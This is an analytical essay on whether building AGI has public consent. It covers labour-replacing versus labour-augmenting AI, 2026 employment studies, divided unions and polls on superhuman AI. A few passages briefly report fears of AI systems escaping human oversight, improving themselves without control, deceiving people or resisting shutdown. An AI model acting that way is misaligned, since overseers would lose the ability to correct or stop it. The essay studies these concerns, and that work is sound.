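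In the second case, American voters overwhelmingly approve AGI, and the system affects every country. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Their vote would give the project democratic authorisation at home, but the reason for giving them a say, that AGI would change their lives, applies to everyone else too. Something similar happened in 1954, when the elected US government tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. Fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom could vote in American elections.

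Torres wants people of every nation to take part in designing AI from the start. Taken literally, a rule that everyone affected must agree would give each person a veto. It would block nearly everything large countries do, since their interest rates and power stations affect foreigners too. A decision not to build AGI would also need everyone's agreement, because it affects people who might have benefited. A more workable rule would require wider agreement only when one country's decision could do grave and lasting harm to others. Governments could reach that agreement by treaty, as they did over nuclear tests, but many don't answer to their own people and so can't consent for them.

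## Replacing workers or helping them

Even a goal that everyone voted for could be bad for people who live on wages. Labour critics of AGI object to OpenAI's definition of it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that, under this definition, developers make progress when a system can do a job without the person who used to do it. A program that helps a nurse spot an infection earlier makes the nurse better at the job, but it doesn't bring the developer closer to AGI unless it could also do the job alone.

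Labour-replacing AI is designed to do a worker's tasks without the worker, while labour-augmenting AI is designed to make a worker more productive or able to do new tasks. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote that human-level AI would mean that most of the tasks people do for pay "could be automated". But AI that outperforms workers doesn't necessarily replace them, since an employer still has to buy it and decide to use it in their place. The labour critique therefore also has to claim that employers will often choose to automate even when society would be better off if they didn't.

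### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers have been trying to match human intelligence ever since, and that focusing too much on this goal leads into a trap.

His main argument is about bargaining power. Much of what a business needs to know is in its workers' heads. If only one mechanic knows why a machine keeps jamming, the owner has to pay that mechanic properly and listen to the mechanic's complaints. Once software contains the same knowledge, the software's owner can copy it, sell it and stop asking the mechanic. Workers then lose both income and their say in decisions. Because economic power tends to bring political power, they may be caught in a trap, without the power to improve their position even through politics.

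Brynjolfsson also thinks replacing people creates less wealth than enthusiasts expect. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, built machines that did every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots. But their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, not from cheaper versions of old ones.

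The Daedalus story is a good argument against machines that only copy existing jobs, but a weaker one against AGI as the companies now describe it, because inventing things is also economically valuable work, and OpenAI intends its planned automated researcher to do some of it. If such a system succeeds, replacing workers could create a great deal of wealth after all. The worry about bargaining power would then be more serious, since the machines' owners wouldn't need anyone else even to think of new products.

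Brynjolfsson blames the focus on replacing workers on the incentives of three groups. Researchers like to copy human skills because a person who can do something proves that it is possible. Managers like to cut wages, usually their largest cost, and they can easily measure what happens when a machine takes over a familiar task. American lawmakers tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He wants to remove the extra rewards for replacing people, without slowing AI down, so that helping them can compete on equal terms.

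### What a firm gains and what everyone gains

Economists distinguish two effects of automation on jobs. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for workers when machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for workers when automation makes products cheaper or better, so that customers buy more and there is more work in the tasks people still do. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but people flew so much more that airlines employed more pilots. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French Treasury, 2026) describes both effects and concludes that studies can't yet determine which is larger for AI.

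A firm choosing technology compares the profit it would make from each option and doesn't weigh these effects. Suppose a firm employs ten people at 100 each, and together they produce goods worth 1,200. It can replace six of them with an AI system that costs 500 and keeps output at 1,200, or it can keep all ten and spend 100 on a tool that raises their output to 1,320.

| | Before | Replacing six workers | Tool for all ten |
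|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,320 |
| Wages | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the technology | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Left for the firm | 200 | 300 | 220 |
| Wages plus what the firm keeps | 1,200 | 700, plus what the six earn elsewhere | 1,220 |

The firm prefers replacement because it keeps 80 more than it would with the tool. Total income is 1,220 with the tool, and it is higher with replacement only if the six displaced workers earn more than about 87 each elsewhere. If they find jobs that pay 90, replacement raises total income slightly, but each of them takes a pay cut and the firm's owners get all the gain.

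The firm's interest differs from society's because the firm saves 100 for each worker it replaces, while the economy gains only what that worker goes on to produce elsewhere. If the six could earn only 70 each elsewhere, replacing them would leave the firm 100 better off but reduce total income from the original 1,200 to 1,120. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites evidence from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that firms aim automation at jobs that pay people more than they could earn elsewhere. Taxes can make the problem worse. If the firm paid a tax of 10 per worker, its gain from replacing workers rather than using the tool would rise from 80 to 140.

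The example leaves out competition, which might force the firm to cut its prices. Customers would then receive much of the gain and might buy enough to create more work. However, Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report on an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over three years, with no significant fall in their selling prices. The example also leaves out new tasks, such as checking the system's work or selling something that nobody could make before.

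The example also treats the whole 500 as a cost to society, although part of it is probably profit for the AI company. That profit is income for the company's owners. If it is 200, replacement gives the higher total as long as the displaced workers earn more than about 53 each, but the extra income doesn't help those six workers.

Finally, the result depends on the system being expensive. If it cost 200 instead of 500, none of it profit, replacement would give the higher total if the six earned more than about 37 each. As AI gets cheaper, critics have a harder time arguing that replacement makes society poorer, and have to rely more on their complaint about who gets the money.

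### Steering AI towards new tasks

Two centuries of automation haven't driven workers' share of income towards zero, as might be expected if automation reduces the need for workers. In the United States that share rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite a great deal of new machinery. Acemoglu, Restrepo, David Autor and Simon Johnson have all worked on this puzzle. Acemoglu and colleagues think the main explanation is that technology also created new work that required new expertise. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialities that didn't exist in 1940.

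New jobs haven't always gone to the people who lost old ones. Before 1980, skilled factory and office jobs appeared about as fast as automation eliminated them. Since then, much of the new work has required a degree. In manufacturing, where automation was heaviest, workers' share of the value they helped produce fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

Acemoglu and colleagues want AI to create more new work, and they illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. American aircraft mechanics earn a median of $79,000, and their job requires training and federal certification. The first tool gives instructions that anyone can follow, so airlines stop paying for expertise. The second advises trained mechanics on hard faults and fills in their paperwork. This makes them more capable, but novices who use the tool may compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics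 to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut. It is the only tool the three economists call "unequivocally pro-worker".

They use "labor-augmenting" more narrowly than most people do, to mean technology that makes workers better at their existing tasks, as an electric cable stripper does for an electrician. Even this kind of technology can lower wages if the price of the work falls faster than output rises. Only technology that creates new tasks is certain to meet their demanding standard.

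Firms have several reasons to neglect such technology even when it would be profitable. Managers in conflict with a union may want machines that make its members easier to replace. Large AI companies have learned to sell automation to businesses, and start-ups build what the large AI companies will buy. The three economists also blame the pursuit of AGI, because they think AI researchers are "gripped by an ideological vision" in which machines that exceed all human abilities are the highest aim. They admit that economists have little to say about how to change a field's ideology, so their nine proposals are about money and law.

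The most promising proposal is for governments to use their influence as customers. Public insurance pays for about 43% of American health care, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Governments could therefore ask for tools that support nurses and teachers, and pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with an AI's help. Officials would need to understand AI to do this, so the economists want a group of experts within the federal government that every agency could consult. They would also fund research on how people and AI can work well together, offer prizes for the best designs, equalise the taxes on hiring people and buying software, and enforce antitrust law more strictly. They would give workers more say over AI and legal protection for their expertise, and change licensing rules so that well-equipped nurses could do some of a doctor's work.

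The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anybody knows what pro-worker AI is. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he points out that expertise commands high pay when it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability also makes that ability less valuable. People who could read earned a premium until universal education made reading common, but nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Gans also argues that economists can't predict a technology's effects well enough to sort tools in advance, and that the nine proposals don't follow from any clear market failure.

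His point about education is good and suggests that Acemoglu and colleagues give too much weight to workers who already have scarce skills. The last criticism is too sweeping. A tax system that favours machines over people has a specific bias, and taxing them equally would correct it without anyone having to predict which tools will help workers.

The other proposals depend on predicting how a technology will affect jobs, which is difficult. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that these effects depend on millions of business decisions, not on a plan made in Washington. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves describe two tools that illustrate the problem. One company makes an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the result, aiming to build their confidence. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss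 delivery drivers. The economists guess that the two are technically much the same and differ in intention. They admit they can't say which model will win, so a government that funded tools like the cleaners' assistant could end up with tools like Amazon's app.

The American government has changed the course of technology before. In 2009, Congress decided to pay hospitals that adopted electronic records and penalize those that didn't. Within a decade, the share of hospitals that had electronic records rose from about 10% to nearly 100%. But the policy didn't ensure that the records made doctors' jobs better, and many doctors complain that the records have given them more clerical work.

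The proposals also depend on how good AI becomes. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a partner than as a replacement because it makes too many mistakes to act alone but can still give useful advice. This argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes. They also doubt that AGI is near, but their case for preparing for several possible futures doesn't depend on that. If AGI comes late or never, people will need skills and tools that a society sure of AGI would have neglected to develop.

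### Employment studies from 2026

The most detailed evidence about jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. From January 2021 to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) followed the same set of American firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They ranked occupations by how much language models could affect the work, divided them into fifths and compared how employment changed in each fifth after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

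They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no such gap. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them.

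Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude to separate occupations in which users mostly hand tasks to the model from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed over tasks, but showed no similar decline where use was mostly collaborative. For workers over 40, collaborative use was associated with slightly faster job growth.

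There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The gap in young people's job growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of people with degrees in each occupation had the largest effect, cutting the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to about 8, which could be due to chance. The job market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons, or AI may affect graduates first because it is good at what textbooks teach. The researchers say their results are descriptive and don't show what AI caused.

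France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI could most easily do or assist with the tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer people were also leaving or losing permanent jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was similar to that at other firms. The study found fewer people getting started in permanent jobs, which is different from the replacement of existing workers described in a French press headline that called remote workers "the first to be replaced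 by AI".

Canadian evidence gives even less support to the view that AI is destroying jobs. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) compared occupations by how exposed they are to AI and how well AI complements them. Employment generally grew in all of them between November 2022 and December 2025. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that growth was slower for people under 30 and for people without a degree. The slower growth among people without a degree doesn't fit the idea that AI is harming graduates first.

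Other Canadian research is mixed. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs. That resembles the American and French findings, although the bank measured the change from 2019, well before ChatGPT. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth job market was concentrated among teenagers, more than 20% of whom were unemployed by mid-2026. Few teenagers work in fields like software or law, so something besides AI must be keeping employers from hiring them.

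Taken together, the studies make it plausible that AI has already made some careers harder to enter. They are much weaker evidence about the goal of AGI, because none compared companies that aim at AGI with companies that aim at something else. The American results for delegating tasks to AI and for working with it both come from people using Claude, a single general-purpose model, so the difference lay in how people used the model, not in what its makers were trying to build. This supports Brynjolfsson's claim that replacement and help have different effects, but it weakens the claim that a laboratory's goal decides which one workers get. Steady total employment also gives supporters of AGI little reassurance, because the data describe systems that still needed people for most work, whereas AGI is supposed not to need them.

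### Divided unions

Several AI executives have said that they expect jobs to disappear. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, quotes Sam Altman's 2023 prediction that jobs are "definitely going to go away, full stop", though Altman softened this in May 2026. Dario Amodei has warned that AI could push unemployment as high as 20%. AI affects union members in very different ways, so unions have not opposed these companies together.

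The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, concentrates on what employers do with AI. Its president, Liz Shuler, calls AI the biggest threat to working people in our lifetime but says that unions aren't against technology, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026). She cites employers who track people's movements by GPS or dismiss them for taking long breaks, and she wants to stop companies from monitoring toilet visits and sharing data about their staff. In the federation's spring 2026 survey, 95% said that employers must not use AI for hiring or for watching people at work, and 92% said it was important to hold employers to account for their AI policies. These demands concern how employers manage workers, so an employer could meet all of them and still replace its whole staff.

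Construction workers have gained from the race to build AI. In July 2026 American spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. Excluding data centres, private spending on non-residential construction fell by nearly 8% in the year to June. In Northern Virginia, a branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has taken on hundreds of apprentices. A coalition of 14 construction unions agreed a training partnership with OpenAI in March and announced a labour agreement covering a Stargate campus in Michigan in April. Mills Rodrigo reports that construction unions have led opposition to state and national limits on data centres.

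Other unions want those limits. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data-centre construction until federal safeguards are in place. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support it. The disagreement became public in August, when an official of the electricians' branch defended data centres in the *New York Times*. The president of an office workers' union replied in the *Guardian* that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Both were representing their members' interests, since electricians earn wages building data centres and office workers may lose theirs once the centres are running.

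The American Federation of Teachers has tried both to take part in AI and to restrain it. With money and help from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, it trains teachers to use AI. Over the summer its president, Randi Weingarten, said the union didn't support a national moratorium on data centres. Then, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, published on 1 December 2026, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. The pause would last until there are enforceable, independently verified safeguards. She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without meaningful human control.

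The statement objects that the race continues without "the public's consent" and with too little regard for workers' economic security, but it is mainly about danger. Weingarten, who isn't asking anyone to give up AI, contrasts tools that help a teacher teach or a nurse care for a patient with increasingly autonomous systems that could escape human oversight. This is close to the distinction between helping workers and replacing them, but a perfectly safe system could still replace most teachers, and the proposed pause wouldn't stop it. The union's partners sell both kinds of AI, often as the same model, so a pause on their most capable systems could also delay better classroom tools.

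Union members also have savings at stake. In September the teachers' union asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate the AI industry's debts, because a crash could damage its members' pensions. Mills Rodrigo observes that many workers' financial futures now depend on AI succeeding, whatever their unions think of it.

Data workers, who label examples and rate answers so that models can learn from them, have had much less influence than electricians. Both groups owe their jobs to the demand for AI, but electricians have licences, unions and a skill in short supply, while a company that loses a data labeller in Nairobi can usually find another. In May 2024, 97 Kenyan data labellers and content moderators wrote to President Biden that their conditions amounted to "modern day slavery". They described low pay, lasting distress from viewing violent material, and retaliation against people who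 tried to organise. Better conditions would resolve these complaints even if the companies kept AGI as their goal.

Many other people are becoming data workers without choosing to. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "expertise theft" to describe AI companies training models on the work of authors, translators and artists without paying them, and employers training models on their own staff's performance. Someone who corrects a model's mistakes all day may be training their replacement without knowing it, which few people would do willingly. Legal ownership of their expertise would give such workers something to bargain with, although one translator's work adds little to a model trained on the work of millions of people.

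### Freedom from work

Some supporters of AGI say that replacing workers is the point. Many jobs are dull, exhausting or dangerous, and most people do them for the money. Few people miss washing clothes by hand for a living. If machines could produce everything people need, objecting to replacement would mean keeping people at work just so they could earn wages. Elon Musk has said that in a good outcome "probably none of us will have a job", and that anyone who wants one could have it as a hobby.

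The ten-worker firm shows the appeal of this. Suppose the replacement system costs only 100 and the six displaced workers never take another job. Total income falls from 1,200 to 1,100, but six people have all their time to themselves. The firm now keeps 700, so its owners could pay each of the six about 83 a year for life and still have the 200 they started with. Most people would probably accept that offer, but nothing obliges the owners to make it.

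Brynjolfsson grants that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, but thinks the recipients would depend "precariously" on whoever controlled the technology. He compares this to free trade. Economists correctly predicted that trade would make countries richer, and said the winners could compensate the losers. But as the winners gained power, they backed out of doing so, and many workers ended up worse off.

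Retired people are a counterexample. They have no work to withhold, yet in most rich democracies they have kept their pensions through many changes of government, because they vote and because younger people hope to retire one day too. People without jobs could still vote. They would also far outnumber the people who lost from free trade, and could make their income a legal right, for instance through dividends from AI profits. But pensioners have allies among people who still work and pay taxes. If hardly anyone worked, governments would depend on a few companies for most of their revenue, and those companies would be in a strong position to bargain over it.

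Work also gives people more than money. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking job losses to early deaths, broken families and drug abuse. The people studied lost their income while others kept theirs, often in towns where several employers had closed, so the research can't show how people would live if everybody were free and well off.

Even if AGI eventually brings abundance, workers may lose income long before they benefit from it. British handloom weavers lost about two-thirds of their earnings in the early nineteenth century, as textile mills took over their trade. Wages in Britain eventually rose once railways, engineering and office work had created new jobs, but many of the weavers had died by then.

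## What surveys find about the public's wishes

Some critics say that companies are building AGI against the public's wishes, and surveys can partly check that claim. Most well-known polls about AI cover whether people think it is good or bad, or whether it is moving too fast. Two other questions bear directly on the companies' goal: whether anyone should build AGI or superintelligence at all, and which uses of AI people want first. People's opinions of current AI can differ from their views on these questions. For example, someone who likes chatbots may want development to stop there.

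Surveys record the opinions people state when asked, usually without preparation. Eileen Yam, who works on AI surveys at the Pew Research Center in the United States, told 80,000 Hours that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. On some questions, a fifth of respondents or slightly more choose "not sure" when Pew offers it. A poll without that option counts some of those people as supporters or opponents.

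### Whether AI is good or bad

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026, and in all five more people viewed AI negatively than positively. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. For example, one in five under-30s in an opt-in American poll called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to randomly recruited people.

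How negatively Americans judge AI in surveys depends heavily on the answers they can choose from. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) included the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose it, while 9% said AI does more good than harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in March, did not include that option, and 34% said AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, though Gallup's question was more general. Pew Research Center asked two different questions during the year. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports how people feel about AI, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how they think it will affect society.

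| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | What effect will AI have on society over the next 20 years? | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | 4–11 May, 3,270 adults | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
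| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

In Pew's survey, respondents who are more concerned than excited about AI outnumber those who are more excited by almost six to one. In Quinnipiac's, pessimists outnumber optimists by less than two to one, so campaigners can cite whichever ratio suits their case. Pew's 9% is the share of Americans who are more excited than concerned, not the share who find AI exciting. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found that 35% were very or somewhat excited and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both.

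Two more polls found similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 42% of 1,320 adults surveyed between 16 June and 19 July expected AI to affect the United States badly over the next decade, while 17% expected it to do good. In October, Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% called it "extremely good".

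It is less clear when opinion soured. On Pew's question, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and has hardly changed since. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 40% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more Americans now worry about AI moving too fast, and that young adults drove a rise in concern about education and the environment. Gallup also found the sharpest change among adults under 30, whose "more harm than good" share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

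Many people share the labour critics' forecast. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Both beliefs could be right if AI mainly makes it harder for newcomers to get hired, as the employment studies suggest it may.

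### Whether AI is moving too fast

Polls that recruit respondents in different ways all find that most people think AI is developing too fast. In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% said "too fast" and 8% "too slow", and majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought development was too fast. In a poll for the Economist at the turn of June by YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents said "too quickly", and 1% of respondents said "too slowly" (YouGov, 2026).

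It is harder to establish what people want done about the speed of AI development. The September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. About 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it.

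People can want slower AI development without rejecting the goal of AGI. The 47% who want it slower may well include people who would like AGI in 2040, people who never want it, and people who have never thought about it. OpenAI now also accepts that there may be reasons to slow frontier development, so a poll about pace no longer neatly separates the companies from their critics.

Fear of catastrophe doesn't show what people think of the goal either. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. A ban on superintelligence would address the second fear better than the first, since people can do serious damage with less capable systems.

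### Whether anyone should build superhuman AI

The most direct evidence about the goal comes from a survey published on 19 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Three days later, FLI released a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be safe, and strong public support. FLI had a known view and a use for the results, which is a reason to look closely at how the pollsters asked the questions.

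FLI hired the consultancy Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the respondents as randomly selected, but its account of the method doesn't identify the list they came from.

Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project or treating patients. This is close to most definitions of AGI. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to superintelligence. Both descriptions mentioned controversy and summarized the two sides in one sentence. In the description of superhuman AI, respondents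 also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

Respondents then said whether and how developers should proceed. The table combines the pollster's groups with the breakdown in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
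|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous, in the pollster's classification | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

In FLI's headline figure, 64% of respondents think nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. That figure combines people who reject the goal with people who may want it once it is safe. On this evidence, about three in ten Americans reject superintelligence outright, and fewer than two in ten reject expert-level AI. Most of the companies' stated aims are closer to expert-level AI than to superhuman AI, so the critics' strongest figure applies less directly to those aims.

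However, only 16% of respondents accepted the development of superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, and only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible. The poll can support either side, depending on which one needs a majority. If companies must wait for the public's approval, as Lazar and Pascal's argument suggests, approval from 17% is far too little, even though most of the other respondents would not forbid it forever. If companies may continue until the public says no, an outright "no" from 17% is not enough to stop them.

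FLI's results on particular policies look less solid. Some 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, about as many supported regulation like that for medicines, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But regulation "like software", which is regulated far more lightly, was also among the three most popular approaches. Respondents could support every policy on the list, and many evidently supported policies that conflict. Quinnipiac made respondents pick one option, and only 30% picked stopping. The two polls were a year apart and worded differently, but many people who agree to a pause would probably prefer something milder if a pollster offered it.

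The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The arrangement of the pollster's report suggests that people rated a list of dangers before giving their overall position. If so, the dangers would have been fresh in their minds. But the same people had also rated the benefits, many of them highly. For superhuman AI, 67% thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, while 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Nearly as many, 65%, said the same of power becoming concentrated in whoever creates the technology.

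Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI could already do. Among those who scored highest, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. But people who described themselves as experts, used AI daily or worked in technology were more open to unrestricted development. The test result weakens the claim that people oppose superintelligence only because they don't understand AI. However, some of the questions were about AI's ability to deceive people and resist being shut down, and these would have been easier for anyone who already believed AI was dangerous.

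### A survey that seems to find the opposite

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults from a commercial online panel. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran the survey from 7 to 16 October 2025, starting two days after FLI's survey ended. The university, its research foundations and the John Templeton Foundation, a charity, paid for the work. Respondents rated how far they agreed with a series of moral statements.

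| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating AI is wrong, regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |

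These results differ sharply from FLI's 64%. About half of Americans disagree that creating AI is wrong, and slightly more than a third think it would be irresponsible not to create it. The two surveys were only days apart, so timing can't explain the difference.

Much of the difference between survey results comes from what people were thinking about. The Wisconsin researchers described AI as computers performing "certain tasks that normally require human intelligence", and gave examples that already exist, including self-driving cars, photo applications that recognise faces and applications that recommend music. A person can welcome music recommendations and still object to a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. The label also seems to matter. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6% thought "AI" would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 40.3% of the same people thought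 so about "generative AI". If answers can differ by eight points between two such similar labels, they could differ by much more between "AI" and "superhuman AI".

The claims are also worded differently. Anyone who agrees that creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits" has to believe that no cure for any disease could justify it, and almost nobody judges technologies that way. FLI's condition, that developers should first show that a system is safe, is much easier to accept, and rejecting it would sound reckless.

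The two surveys differ much less when compared on the share of people who rejected the technology completely, which is the fairest comparison. In Wisconsin's survey, 26.5% thought creating AI was wrong whatever the benefits, and in FLI's, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Only 17% told FLI that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, which is oddly lower than Wisconsin's 26.5%, since anyone who thinks all AI is wrong should also object to expert-level AI. One possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and about half of Wisconsin's 26.5% agreed only "somewhat". The two samples may also have differed in ways that weighting didn't correct.

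The 35.6% who agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI are also weak evidence for supporters of the companies. Almost as many people disagreed, and the gap of 1.8 points could be due to chance. In the same survey, 59.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that nobody should cross. The Wisconsin researchers describe the public as ambivalent.

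A better test would randomly split a sample in half and ask one half about "AI" and the other about "superhuman AI", with the same question wording and answer options. Any difference in the results would then be due only to the kind of AI asked about. The FLI and Wisconsin surveys differed in wording, descriptions and samples as well as in the kind of AI, so nobody can say how many percentage points each difference contributed.

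### Sponsors, and the costs they leave out

A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which result to put in the headline. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with majorities among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%).

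The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator sets rules, and it would ban superintelligence permanently. Voters gave a single answer on the whole bill, so those who wanted the pause but disliked the ban could not say so. The bill also covers systems that can resist being shut down, which few people would defend. Combining these provisions may help explain why 68% backed the bill when only 30% had told FLI "never" a year earlier. Opposition may also have grown because several AI researchers had just warned publicly that their industry could kill everyone.

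The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has a similar problem. The institute, which studies and polls on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch seems to have no downside, and even people who want superintelligence would probably want one, so the result is little evidence of whether voters support the goal of building artificial general intelligence.

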